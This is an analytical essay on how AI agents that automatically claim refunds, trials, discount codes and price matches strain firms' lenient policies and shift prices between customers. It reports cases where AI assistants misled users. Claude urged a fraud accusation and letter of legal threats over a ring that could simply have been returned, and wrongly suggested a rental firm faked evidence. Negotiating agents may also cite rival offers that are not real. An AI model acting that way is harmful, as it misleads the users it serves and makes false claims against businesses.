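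At the conference, Stripe said its models detect 155,000 fraudulent trials a day with 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the trials they flag are fraudulent by Stripe's definition. The models therefore wrongly flag about 7,750 trials a day. The number of honest customers flagged could be higher, because Stripe might count a person who took one trial and cancelled it promptly as a correct detection. Stripe does not separate these customers from people who open dozens of accounts.

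### Two firms that gave up free trials

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for writing software, used to offer a generous trial without asking for a card. Jacob Witt, a product manager there, told the Stripe conference that the computing cost of these trials came to rival that of some groups of paying users. Cursor began asking for a card and later dropped the trial. It now has a free plan that allows a few minutes of use.

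The company had worried that requiring a card would lose it customers, but conversion fell only slightly. Witt thinks this was because people no longer needed convincing that AI was useful. Later, even among customers whom Cursor could identify as trustworthy, offering a trial made little difference to how many subscribed. This fits the newspaper experiment, in which hardly anyone learned enough from a trial to start paying the full price. A firm whose trials win few extra subscribers has little reason to keep them once abuse makes them expensive.

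Smaller companies have less money to lose. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers, alone and without outside investors. She says in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) that abuse cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year and took up almost all of her engineering effort. Fraudsters farmed free trials and resold promotional codes. They also built relays on top of her product and connected software that ran it around the clock. Some of the computing she paid for was used to make maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. In November 2026 she announced that she had ended free trials for good.

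Farming and reselling are very different from having an agent cancel a trial on time. Customers who do only the latter have also lost ChatPRD's trial, though nothing in the story suggests that honest cancellations caused its removal.

### Promotional codes

There is less evidence on promotional codes. Ravelin, another seller of fraud detection, asked more than 1,500 merchants in ten countries which kinds of fraud cost them most. The share who named promotion abuse rose from 19% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, while the share who named refund abuse rose from 21% to 28%. Ravelin defines promotion abuse as a breach of the merchant's policies, so its figures do not cover a shopper whose agent finds a valid code and uses it once.

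Such a shopper would also pass most fraud checks. Stripe's documentation gives a sample rule that blocks a payment when more than three customers in a year have used the same coupon with the same card. The rule allows a family to share a card, and an agent that applies one code to one order would never trigger it. Bakouch also distinguishes agents that customers have authorised from malicious bots that "abuse promotional pricing". Radar now scores each payment on Stripe's checkout page on how likely it is to come from such a bot.

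Rodemeier's furniture experiment is still the best guide to what honest agents would do. In it, 53% of buyers got a discount when they had to enter a code, and 88% got it when it was automatic. With a 10% code, the shop's average discount would rise from 5.3% to 8.8% of sales, assuming that users and non-users spend the same amount. Agents could raise it further because they can search for codes their users have never seen, whereas Rodemeier's shop had shown its visitors the code.

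Searching for codes also makes it harder to stay within the terms. A shop may send one code to newsletter subscribers, another to students and a third to a customer whose parcel arrived late. If the newsletter code is open to anyone, using it is maximal use. A shopper who falsely confirms that she is a student to use the student code is making a false statement. An agent that tries every code it can find may not be able to tell which kind it has found.

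### Returns and help with writing claims

Almost half (49.79%) of the 2,091 people surveyed for Riskified's *Rewriting the rules on returns* had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT to help with a return or refund claim. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, commissioned the survey from the research firm eTail Insights. The respondents came from seven markets, with just over half from the United States, and all had made an online transaction in the previous three months.

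Riskified announced the result in *Return Abuse Goes Mainstream as Nearly Half of Consumers Use AI* (2026). Its commentary in *The new returns reality* is more careful than that title. There, the company accepts that using AI is not inherently abusive, and that people use it for anything from explaining a real grievance clearly to making a doubtful one more persuasive.

The survey asked whether people had ever had such help, so someone who once asked ChatGPT to tidy up an email counts the same as someone who uses it every week. It also doesn't show how many would have claimed without that help. If most would have, AI changed the wording of their claims but not the take-up rate. Schmitz and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their cases from government offices.

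Riskified also found that only 15.02% of people rejected all the manipulative practices in the survey, and so claims that 85% regard some "strategic or deceptive" behaviour as normal. That figure combines very different kinds of conduct. Bracketing, which means ordering several sizes or colours and returning the ones that don't suit, seemed reasonable to 42.28%. At a shop that takes anything back for free, this is within the terms and close to what the policy is for. Fewer people, 24.49%, were comfortable with wardrobing, which means wearing something and then returning it. Some shops' terms allow this, but at other shops it is deceptive.

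Digital Transactions' *Consumers Are Tasking AI To Help With Returns* (2026) adds that 46% think it acceptable to return something because it looks different in person. If Riskified counted this as a strategic practice, some of the 85% approve only of using a return policy as intended. The article also says that 42% of people "participate in" bracketing, but Riskified reported only that they find it reasonable.

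One retail leader interviewed by eTail Insights regarded bracketing as a natural result of buying clothes online. According to Digital Transactions, this person thought most retailers had already allowed for it in their margins, but that its growing scale could squeeze those margins. AI is only one possible cause of that growth. Riskified found that 51% of respondents had seen posts about returns on social media, and 30% of those had used a tactic they found there. That is about 15% of everyone surveyed, and they could have learned the tactic without AI.

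Data from outside the fraud prevention industry is scarce. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, found that 9% of returns are fraudulent, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Retailers have their own interest in the subject, but they do not sell software to detect fraud. When it launched a product to prevent abusive refunds, Riskified said that they make up one in four refund dollars. It had analyzed more than a million refund claims from 2024 at three large retailers, focusing on parcels and items that customers said had never arrived, and had used its own models to identify suspicious claims. Claims for missing goods are not returns, so both figures can be right.

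None of these figures compares returns before and after people began using AI. They also cover only fraud, such as sending a shop a faked photograph of a damaged item, and not returns by honest shoppers whose AI agents remind them to send back a coat before the deadline.

### Agents that negotiate refunds

Some AI agents make claims on their own, mostly by phone. Pine, a start-up that raised $25 million in December 2025, makes one such agent. The user describes the problem, such as a disputed charge or a higher bill. According to Pine's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026), the agent looks up the billing company's prices and promotions and what its rivals charge, then phones the company, works through the automated menu and waits on hold. When a human answers, the agent explains the problem and negotiates, and afterwards it sends the user a summary.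 Pine (2025) says users pay either by the task or only when the agent succeeds.

Paribus and Earny asked for amounts that a published policy or price had already set, but Pine's agent can ask for money that no policy fixes, so persistence matters more. Pine's *How AI Agents Are Changing Consumer Advocacy* (2026) says that agents are as persistent on the tenth call as on the first. A firm that used to settle with the few customers who phoned three times may now face the same persistence from every customer with an agent.

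Pine has given conflicting figures for how much it saves consumers. Its chief executive, Stanley Wei, told Pulse 2.0's *Pine AI* that the company had saved them more than $37 million, an average of $750 per user. Pine's website gives more than $3 million for over 150,000 users, or about $20 each. The figures may date from different times, but $37 million would give only about 49,000 people $750 each, far fewer than 150,000, so Wei's average may leave out users for whom the agent saved nothing. Both sources put the success rate in negotiations at about 93%, but neither defines how large a saving counts as a success. The savings Pine describes come largely from phone, internet and insurance bills, and the company does not say how much came from goodwill refunds.

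An agent stays within a firm's terms when it asks for a discount that the firm is free to refuse, however often it asks. But it makes a false statement if it says its user is about to leave for a rival when she has no such plan. Pine advertises that agents present competing offers and know the right phrases. Its success rate does not show how often those offers and phrases were true.

### Complaints that go wrong

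AI can also make a customer less likely to get a refund. Couch-Friedman (2026), who takes up travellers' complaints for The Points Guy, says companies often ignore AI-written letters full of legal threats and invented laws. In her main example, a passenger bought a $25,000 ring on a Royal Caribbean cruise and regretted it as soon as she got home. When she asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its opinion, it told her she was a victim of predatory sales practices and advised her to dispute the card payment and report the jeweller, Effy, for fraud. It also wrote a letter to the cruise line's president and legal department.

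Effy would have taken the ring back for a full refund within 30 days, or for store credit within 60. The passenger had missed both deadlines and lost her card dispute by the time she contacted Couch-Friedman. Royal Caribbean declined to comment, and Couch-Friedman thinks the accusations had ended any chance of a goodwill gesture. The passenger had an AI model's help throughout but still missed this lenient policy. An agent that checked the return terms first would have served her far better.

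In another case, Claude told a woman that the car rental company Sixt might have falsified its evidence of damage, because all the photographs had the same timestamp. The timestamps matched because she had uploaded only the pictures taken as she drove away at the start of the rental. She asked Couch-Friedman for help before sending the accusation.

These cases are weak evidence of how often AI-written complaints fail, because people whose letters worked had no reason to contact her. Pine's success rate has the opposite bias, since the company chooses what to publish. The two accounts also concern different approaches. Couch-Friedman objects to threats and false claims but is happy for people to use AI to organise or shorten a complaint. Firms might not recognise a polite, accurate letter as AI-written, and then they couldn't ignore it for that reason.

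Firms seem to be losing one way of judging complaints. According to Riskified, a well-constructed return claim used to suggest a legitimate customer but is now a much less reliable sign. This is what we would expect if the effort of making a claim acts as a filter. Riskified, which sells tools for the purpose, recommends judging customers by their purchase and return history instead.

Some goodwill refunds are automatic. Cursor used to waive the charge whenever a request to its AI ended in an error, because it assumed the error was its own fault. This cost little when a request used two or three cents of computing, but Witt says a single long request can now cost $100. Some users discovered that cancelling a request counted as an error. They let the AI write nearly all the code, cancelled at the last moment and kept the code without paying, and others posted instructions online.

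Cursor ended the policy, which led to two days of protests on its forum. The company almost reversed its decision before concluding that many of the protests came from bots. The users who exploited the policy didn't state anything false, but they made a deliberate cancellation look like a technical failure, which is closer to a false statement than to maximal use. Customers whose requests really had failed lost the benefit of a policy that required no proof.

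### Why honest claims are hard to count

An agent that cancels one trial on time, uses a valid code or returns an item within the deadline leaves the same kind of record as any other customer who does so. These claims are harder to spot than 86,000 accounts belonging to one person. Fraud detectors are not designed to flag them, except where a definition like Stripe's includes them, and surveys about drafting count people who still made the claim themselves. Low numbers for honest automated claiming would therefore be weak evidence that it is rare.

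Huang and Xiao's simulation of car rentals is still the closest thing to a direct measurement. Its customers were language models, so it shows what an agent can do but not how many people will ask one to do it.

Payment companies could supply some of the missing data. Plushcap describes a Stripe system of shared payment tokens, which let an agent pay with its user's card without seeing the card details. A shop that accepts them could compare how often people return goods or use codes when an agent made the purchase and when a person did. This comparison would miss agents that step in only after a human has bought something. People who shop through agents may also have already been keener bargain hunters. The maker of an agent could avoid this second problem by switching on automatic cancellation and refund claims for a random half of the users who wanted them, then comparing how much each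 half received of what it was entitled to.

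## What happens to prices, and who pays, when claims are automatic?

The invented shop lost money at high take-up because the example changed only the number of claims. Real shops can raise their prices, and their rivals can react. Price-match guarantees are a particular worry because economists have argued that a shop has no reason to undercut a rival that matches its prices automatically. Other offers could create a cross-subsidy, in which some customers pay more so that others can pay less. If agents collect refunds for half of a shop's customers, the other half may pay higher shelf prices to cover those refunds.

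### Why matching might keep prices high

A shop that promises to match its rivals' prices signals to them that a price cut will gain them little. A rival that cuts its price earns less from its existing customers and wins few new ones, because the first shop's customers can get the lower price without switching shops. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined this idea in 2015, after the consumer group Which? complained about supermarket pricing. The CMA's *Groceries Pricing Super Complaint response annexes* call it the softening of competition.

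The argument assumes that customers get the lower price without doing anything. *Hassle costs* (Hviid and Shaffer, 1999) showed that price-matching guarantees can support monopoly prices only if shops match automatically. If customers have to ask for the refund, any price increase is small, and if the shops are alike, prices don't rise, however little trouble it takes to ask.

Suppose two shops sell the same food mixer, which costs them $60 and sells for $100. They split 100 customers evenly, so each shop makes $40 on each of 50 sales, or $2,000. Each promises to match the other's price. The first shop considers cutting its price to $99.

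If matching is automatic, the second shop's customers also pay $99 and have no reason to leave. The first shop still sells 50 mixers, now at a margin of $39, and its profit falls to $1,950. But if the second shop's customers must fill in a form to get the match, they can pay the same $99 at the first shop without one. All 50 move, and the first shop makes $3,900. The second shop then has a strong reason to cut its own price, so the $100 price does not last.

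An agent that files the claim reduces this trouble to almost nothing for its user. That suggests agents could make price-match guarantees as harmful as economists once feared, but in the mixer example nearly everyone would need one. Let *a* be the share of customers with agents, and assume that these customers stay where they are and get the match. The first shop's profit after the cut is then 39 × (100 − 50*a*). With half of customers assisted, the cut raises its profit from $2,000 to $2,925, and with 90% assisted to $2,145. The cut stops paying only when about 97% of customers have agents. (These figures only illustrate the argument. They do not come from Hviid and Shaffer.)

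The 97% figure assumes that every customer without an agent would change shops to save a dollar. Many would stay because they like their usual shop or live closer to it. If only one in ten would move, the price cut stops being profitable once about 74% of customers have agents. The CMA notes more generally that the cost of switching shops encourages people to rely on a price match, which discourages price cuts.

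The example also assumes that agents keep their users at the more expensive shop. An agent told to find the lowest price might buy from the shop that offers it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may have lower search costs or more information about what is on sale, and either could intensify competition. If half of the assisted customers moved to the first shop, its price cut would earn it $2,925 even if every customer had an agent. Agents are more likely to claim a price match when the customer has already bought the mixer, because switching shops would mean returning it.

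Price-drop refunds can discourage price cuts in a different way, because a shop that lowers its price owes money to its recent customers. Suppose the first shop sold 50 mixers last month at $100, and a cut to $90 would bring in 20 extra customers this month. Before refunds, the cut would raise profit by $100, to $2,100. If 4% of last month's buyers claim, refunds cost $20 and the cut still adds $80 to profit. If 90% claim, refunds cost $450, and the shop earns more by keeping the price at $100. Shops may therefore cut prices less often when most buyers claim.

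*The price-matching dilemma* (Constantinou and Bernhardt, 2018) cites two papers with conflicting conclusions about how refunds for later price drops affect prices. Hviid and Shaffer argued in 2010 that price matching should raise prices even more when shops also offer these refunds. But Chen and Liu found in 2011 that prices in the industry fell after the American electronics chain Best Buy introduced both promises.

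### When one shop sets its price first

Hviid and Shaffer's result also depends on timing. They assume that shops set their prices at the same time, as Trost (2016) points out in *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders*, an early draft. In his example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly along it. The product costs nothing to make, each customer values it at 4, and travelling the whole street costs 1. If the shops set prices at the same time and claiming takes any effort, both charge 1, whereas a cartel would charge 3.5.

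Prices can stay close to the cartel's if one shop posts its price first, promises to match any lower price, and cannot change either afterwards. Suppose customers find claiming the match as much trouble as paying 0.2 more. The second shop gains nothing by undercutting by more than 0.2, because the first shop's customers would then claim. The first shop therefore posts 3.6, and the second charges 3.4 and serves 60% of the customers on the street. Without the guarantee, the first would have charged 1.5 and the second 1.25.

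This works in Trost's example as long as the hassle of claiming is below about 0.71. If agents reduced it from 0.8 to 0.2 for everyone, prices would more than double. That is much more worrying than the 97% in the mixer example, though Trost assumes the same hassle for every customer, so the example does not show how many would need an agent to produce this result. The result also requires the first shop to keep its price after its rival undercuts it. A chain that prints a catalogue might do that, but an online seller with software that reprices in seconds would not have to.

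Robbiano (2025), in *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hassle. He models online sellers that constantly watch each other's prices. He argues that if the sellers all have the same costs, guarantees keep prices high only when refunds are enough of a hassle to claim, because the hassle limits what a seller can gain by undercutting.

That step is hard to accept, because customers who find refunds too much trouble are the ones an undercutting seller can win, and in Robbiano's proof a seller that undercuts slightly takes almost the whole market. Prices stay up in the model because of the threat that all sellers will respond by charging no more than cost forever, and that threat could work without a price-match guarantee. The model therefore gives little reason to think that agents would bring prices down by removing hassle.

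Robbiano's second model is more useful here. Sellers have different costs, and a high-cost seller promises to match a cheaper seller's price. Watchful customers claim the difference, and the rest pay the full price. In his simulations, making refunds automatic works better than banning guarantees, because customers keep the protection and those who don't claim no longer pay extra. Agents would have much the same effect if everyone had one, but if only some people did, the others would still pay the full price.

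### What happened in real markets

Evidence on whether price-matching guarantees raise prices is mixed. Mamadehussene estimated in *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* that they raised the prices people paid for car tyres by 1% to 8%, with the strongest effect on price-sensitive customers. The estimate comes from a model fitted to price data, not from a comparison of the market with and without guarantees. Mañez (2006) studied prices at three supermarkets in *Unbeatable Value Low‐Price Guarantee* and concluded that the one offering a guarantee probably used it to advertise prices that were already low.

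British supermarkets later matched prices without shoppers having to claim, which is close to what agents might bring about. InternetRetailing's *Tesco brings together price and convenience with cross-channel brand matching* reported that Tesco would take the difference off the bill, at the till or online, whenever branded goods cost more than at Asda, Morrisons or Sainsbury's. Tesco's research had found that 35% of supermarket shoppers had never used a price-matching scheme in store, and 80% of online shoppers had never used one online. Constantinou and Bernhardt add that the scheme applied only to purchases of at least ten products and refunded at most £20. Sainsbury's used to issue its vouchers automatically, for use on the next visit.

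A long price war followed the adoption of these guarantees, and the supermarkets' profits and share prices fell sharply. Constantinou and Bernhardt explain how price matching could have contributed. A supermarket makes more on its own-label cereal than on a famous brand, so it has a reason to overprice the brand. Supermarkets overprice different brands because each has better own-label versions of different products. A guarantee reduces the price of each brand to the lower of the two shops' prices, and the shop that overpriced the brand then has to cut its own-label price to keep its own version attractive.

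Shoppers see the guarantee before they see the prices, so offering one attracts them. When travel to either shop is cheap, each shop gains by offering a guarantee whatever the other does, but when both offer one, both earn less than if neither did. When travel is expensive, neither shop offers one.

Constantinou and Bernhardt acknowledge a competing explanation for the price war, which is that low-cost chains were expanding at the same time. *The rise of discounters and its impact on concentration, market power and welfare*, a working paper on British groceries from 2002 to 2021, modelled the market for breakfast cereals and found that this expansion reduced average prices. The guarantees may also have mattered less to shoppers than Constantinou and Bernhardt's model requires. In a CMA survey of 1,493 main household shoppers in May 2015, only 2% mentioned price matching as a reason for choosing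 their supermarket. However, many schemes at the time still paid by voucher, and some shoppers let the vouchers expire.

The price war does not refute Hviid and Shaffer. In Trost's version of their model, when matching takes no effort, any price from the competitive level to the cartel level can last. Automatic matching therefore makes high prices possible but not certain. British supermarkets avoided them, whatever the reason, so automation alone is not enough to end competition.

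Hviid (2013) describes how price matching can also affect wholesale prices. If every supermarket matches the others' prices on branded goods, none can gain customers by cutting those prices, so a manufacturer can raise its wholesale price with less fear of losing sales. Hviid also noted that data on the effects of price promises were hard to obtain, and two years later the CMA still found little evidence and no clear direction of effect.

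Some supermarkets now match prices without requiring a claim. Under the schemes described in Which?'s *Aldi Price Match scheme secrets*, they set the prices of chosen products to match Aldi's. Which? counted 898 such products at Sainsbury's and 761 at Tesco. Every shopper pays the same price for them, so an AI agent has nothing to claim.

Where customers do have to claim, agents could make the claim rate more informative. The CMA points out that if guarantees soften competition, few people should claim, because shops charge much the same and there is little to refund. At present, few claims could also mean that customers don't bother. If agents checked every purchase, that explanation could be ruled out, and a low claim rate would be evidence that prices had converged, though not of whether they had converged at a high or low level.

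For now, only some customers have agents to help them claim, so the more immediate concern is unequal prices. The CMA notes that a scheme customers have to activate can sort them as a coupon does, so that people who don't claim pay more. Agents change who claims, and shops may change their prices in response.

### The hotel room sold at a loss

Careful customers often pay less because careless ones pay more. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) illustrates this with a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who do not think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80, because the hotel recovers the other $20 from these extras.

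A rival hotel could warn guests about the extras and charge a flat $100. But a guest who heeds the warning can do better by booking the $80 room and avoiding the extras. If she values the effort of avoiding them at $10, her total cost is equivalent to $90. The rival's warning therefore teaches its competitor's guests how to save money without persuading them to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it explains why hidden charges can survive competition. The maker of an AI agent does not face this problem, because its income does not depend on selling rooms.

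The hotel can break even at $80 a room only if every guest pays for the extras. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, when competition leaves no profit and a share *α* of guests do not think ahead, the room price is 100 − 20*α*. As more guests learn to avoid the extras, the room price rises for everyone. The figures below use this formula for guests whose agents avoid the extras with almost no effort.

| Guests with an agent | Price of the room | Guest with an agent pays | Guest without an agent pays |
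|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | – | $100 |
| 25% | $85 | $85 | $105 |
| 50% | $90 | $90 | $110 |
| 90% | $98 | $98 | $118 |

The guest without an agent pays $18 more for the same stay when nine in ten guests have agents than when none do. The extra money goes towards the rooms of guests with agents, which the hotel still sells below cost, rather than to extra profit.

In the model, a hotel drops its $20 charge for extras once enough guests avoid it, but the easier the charge is to avoid, the more guests must do so before the hotel drops it. The hotel's alternative is to sell the extras at a price just low enough that guests don't bother to avoid them. If avoiding them takes $10 of trouble, the hotel can charge everyone $10, which earns more than the $20 charge once more than half of guests think ahead. If an agent reduces the trouble to $1, the hotel could charge everyone only $1, so it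 keeps the $20 charge until more than 95% of guests have learned to avoid it. Agents could therefore prolong the charge for the people who still pay it.

The arithmetic is the same for a lenient refund policy as for the hotel. Suppose a shop sells an item that costs it $100 and offers a $20 refund to anyone who asks. Under full competition, if half its customers claim, the shelf price must be $110, so claimants pay $90 after the refund and the others pay $110. If 90% claim, the price must be $118, so claimants pay $98 and the others $118.

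In this example, people who used to claim by hand end up paying more. If 10% of customers claimed before agents existed, the shelf price was $102 and those customers paid $82 after the refund. At 90% take-up, they pay $98. Their discount was large because few other people claimed it. If everyone claims, the shelf price is $120 and everyone gets $20 back, so they pay the same as if the price were $100 with no refund.

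These examples assume that competition keeps profits at zero and that the seller responds only by changing its main price. A shop with little competition might absorb part of the cost of claims, or raise its price by more. A seller can also drop the charge or the offer altogether.

### A simulated market with assistants

Huang and Xiao let sellers respond in several ways at once in a simulation of the car rental market, published in October 2026. Language models played the 200 renters and six sellers in each of 30 markets. Sellers charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to rent out, and made up the difference with two extra charges. They charged up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter could avoid, and up to $12 for a preselected add-on that could be cancelled online.

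Half of the renters received assistants, which could cancel the add-on with the renter's approval. A tenth of all renters never had one, and Huang and Xiao used this group to measure the effect on unassisted customers. Each seller had a pricing tool that recommended a daily rate and charges. It could also move the charges to an obscure part of the contract, make cancellation difficult, or earn a badge for listing both charges openly and not obstructing cancellation. Sellers could not see which renters had assistants.

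To isolate the effect of the assistants, Huang and Xiao ran each market for eight periods without them and then made several copies of it. In one copy, nobody got an assistant. In the others, half of the renters got one, and the sellers either adapted or kept their earlier terms. All the copies had the same renters and random events. Each ran for another 24 periods, and the main results come from the last eight.

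Assistants reduced their users' spending by $13.7 a day when sellers could not respond, and by $8.7 once sellers adapted. Of that $8.7, $3.7 came from helping renters book a car at all, since without assistants they failed to do so on about 15% of days and had to spend $120 on taxis. The other $5.0 came from lower bills. On the first day, before sellers had adapted, avoided charges made up close to three-quarters of the saving, or about $10. Sellers therefore took back roughly half of the part of the saving that resembles automated claiming.

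The sellers raised the daily rate by $4.4, which recovered a little over half of the income they had lost on the charges, though the estimate is imprecise. Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts this response. But the sellers also reduced the charges, and dropped them completely about a fifth of the time. Unassisted renters paid the higher rate but were billed for the add-on less often, by 30 percentage points.

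The two changes almost cancelled out. Spending by unassisted renters rose by $0.4 a day (95% confidence interval: -$0.6 to $1.3). Huang and Xiao had forecast a rise of $3.6, using a version of the market in which renters and sellers followed fixed rules. A simpler break-even calculation had given $5.

That result is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The first ten markets showed a rise of $1.7, with an interval that just excluded zero, while the next 20 showed a fall of $0.3. Huang and Xiao had decided to pool the two batches before running the second, so its results did not influence that decision. However, prices were still moving by about $2 a period at the end, so the markets had not settled.

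Huang and Xiao tried seven versions of the market, including the main one and the fixed-rule forecast. Unassisted renters generally did worse where sellers had relied more on the charges to begin with. When a second family of language models played every role, sellers relied much less on charges, and unassisted renters spent $4.7 a day less after assistants arrived. When language-model sellers faced simple programmed renters who never read the terms, sellers obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts. Unassisted renters then spent $5.6 more, though the interval around that figure included zero.

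The version with non-readers matters at least as much as the main result for predicting real markets. Renters in the main simulation opened the terms on most days, but almost nobody does so in real life, so a real seller has less reason to give up a hidden charge. The simulation found no detectable burden on unassisted customers, which shows that they don't necessarily pay for everyone else's agents, but $0.4 is a poor estimate of what they would pay in a real market.

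In another test, on six of the markets, Huang and Xiao told sellers that the pricing tool would set the charges. Sellers then had no charges 89% of the time, up from 19%, and the assistants' savings fell from $10.4 to $5.1 a day over the whole run. An assistant that saves money by avoiding charges saves less once the charges are gone, but it can still save money by completing a booking that its user would have failed to make.

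Sellers could obstruct cancellations very effectively. Renters with assistants nearly always cancelled the add-on in time under ordinary conditions, but did so on only 13% of rentals when the seller required a phone call. These assistants acted online, so agents that call companies, as Pine's does, might succeed more often.

The simulation covers charges that customers avoid, not benefits that they claim. The arithmetic is the same for both if the seller only changes its price, but not if it drops the charge or benefit altogether. Dropping a hidden charge helps unassisted customers, who were the ones paying it, while dropping a refund or free return takes it away from everyone, including the unassisted customers who used it. The simulation's most reassuring result came from sellers dropping a harmful charge, so it is weak evidence about what happens when shops drop a generous policy.

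### Who loses when the offer ends

How much customers lose when a shop withdraws an offer depends on whether the offer also protected them or only moved money between them. The $20 refund mostly moves money. If half of customers claim it and the shop then withdraws it, the price falls from $110 to $100 under full competition. Customers who used to claim pay $10 more than before and everyone else pays $10 less, so people without agents may well be better off.

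But they gain only if the shop lowers its price. Citi's cardholders and Amazon's shoppers lost their price-drop refunds whether or not they had used an app, and neither company had to pass on its savings. Customers are also unlikely to insist on a few dollars a year, which are hard to notice in a card fee or a shelf price. Where competition is weak, the firm may keep most of the money, and people who used to claim by hand lose a benefit and get nothing in exchange.

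Newberry and Zhou found that most of the value of free returns on Tmall came from insuring buyers against a bad purchase. A lower price cannot fully replace that insurance, because some people need it far more than others. Without it, those who need it most may stop buying things they cannot inspect first.

Suppose a clothes shop pays $15 to handle each return, and customers send back 20% of orders. Free returns then add $3 to the average cost of an order. If the shop starts charging $15 per return and cuts its prices by $3 per order, a customer who returns one order in ten pays an average of $1.50 per order in return charges, so she saves $1.50 overall. A customer who returns half of her orders because standard sizes seldom fit her pays an average of $7.50 in return charges, so she loses $4.50 per order.

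She is not abusing the policy, and she may never have used an agent. Disabled people who find shops hard to get around and people who live hours from the nearest fitting room could be in the same position, because they have fewer ways to check a purchase before paying. Someone on a low income may not order an $80 coat at all if they risk being stuck with one that doesn't fit. The shop's records would show frequent returns from the customers who do order and a lost sale from the one who doesn't, but not how much any of them needed the policy.

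## How can firms stay generous when claiming takes no effort?

A customer whose clothes seldom fit would rather the shop kept its free returns. Firms can keep such an offer going in several ways when its use rises, but most of them disadvantage people who are honest or don't use an AI agent.

### Caps

The simplest remedy is a cap on claims, like the yearly limit Citi imposed before it ended price-drop refunds. A cap works well when a few people account for most of the cost, but is much less effective when everyone claims a little, which agents make likely.

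Suppose the invented shop's 100,000 sales go to 25,000 customers who buy four items each, and prices fall at random. If every customer has an agent that claims 90% of the time, a limit of one refund a year still leaves about 11,000 claims. They cost $132,000, more than three times what the promise brings in. To break even by shrinking the refunds instead, the shop could pay only about $3 when a price falls by $12. Few shoppers would find that reassuring, so the promise would also bring in less.

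AI companies had the opposite problem, with a few customers using an enormous amount. A flat monthly fee for an AI model is a lenient policy because the company expects subscribers to leave the model idle for most of the week, but an agent can work all night. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), some subscribers were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. If that usage was worth $20,000, it equalled the fees of 100 subscribers on the same plan, though it cost Anthropic less than that if the company counted usage at list prices.

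Anthropic already had a usage limit that reset every five hours. From 28 August it added a weekly cap on all use and another on its Opus 4 model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*. Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Most people on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of the Sonnet 4 model, VentureBeat reported. A week has 168 hours, so this cap left room for one agent working nonstop and mainly affected people who ran several at once. The same plan allowed only 24 to 40 hours a week of Opus 4.

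In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Subscribers could still use these tools with Claude if they paid by usage, which for some meant paying up to 50 times as much as before, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic then seems to have softened its position. It had planned to move agent use to a separate monthly credit on 15 June but paused the change, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that outside apps were still drawing on subscription limits at that point. It also raised Claude Code's weekly limits temporarily, from 13 May to 31 August.

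Caps like these don't restrict most subscribers and may help them, since Anthropic told customers that nonstop use was straining capacity for everyone. But they hurt people who used their plan heavily within its terms. Anthropic also complained of account sharing and resold access, which broke its rules, but a usage cap doesn't distinguish rule-breakers from legitimate heavy users.

### Making claims harder again

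A firm can also make claiming take effort again. Discover required a phone call before a price-drop claim, and a phone-only rule stopped most of the assistants in Huang and Xiao's simulation. But Pine's agents can make the call. Once such agents are common, requiring a call will mainly stop people without an agent. It is hardest on deaf customers, people who work during office hours and anyone who struggles to argue in a second language.

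Friction also stops valid claims. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the law professor David Hoffman cites figures showing that fewer than 1% of people with denied American health insurance claims appealed in 2023. Most of those who appealed won. They probably had stronger cases than the rest, but many of the others probably deserved to win too.

### Fees for frequent returners

A firm can keep its offer open to everyone but charge heavy users a fee. In October 2024 the British fashion retailer ASOS began deducting £3.95 from the refunds of UK customers who returned a lot, unless they kept at least £40 worth of an order. A frequent returner who ordered three £30 dresses would pay the fee if she kept only one, but not if she kept two.

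Mowshowitz would prefer this to wasting customers' time. It also charges nothing to people who return items only occasionally, including most customers without an agent. But the threshold favours people who buy expensive clothes. A customer who keeps one £120 coat out of ten items pays nothing, while someone who keeps one £30 dress out of two may have to pay. The woman whose sizes seldom fit would often have to pay too, whether or not she used an agent.

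### The ombudsman's fee

The best evidence on how a fee changes behaviour comes from outside retail. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Lipson explains in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* that someone whose bank has refused a fraud refund can bring a case for free, online or by phone, without a lawyer. The bank pays a case fee, which was £650 in 2025.

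Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service for individual complaints, but claims management companies and law firms learned to submit complaints in bulk. These professional representatives can take up to 30% of a client's compensation. They brought about 47% of cases between April and December 2024, according to the service. Submitting a weak case cost them little, and they abandoned many.

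On 1 April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) began charging professional representatives £250 a case after the first ten each year. They got £175 back if the client won, so a successful case cost them £75. Consumers still paid nothing, and the service was also free for charities, relatives or friends who helped them.

The fee made weak cases unprofitable, especially small ones. If a case has a 25% chance of success, the representative pays an average fee of £206. A representative who takes 30% of the compensation needs an award of at least £2,750 to recover that fee, not counting work on the case. At a 75% chance of success, an award of about £530 is enough.

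The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* compares the year before the fee with the year after, leaving out complaints about car loan commission, which were arriving in huge numbers at the time.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from professional representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| All other cases | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Represented cases that consumers won | 25% | 37% |
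| Direct cases that consumers won | 35% | 30% |
| Represented cases abandoned | 19% | 1% |

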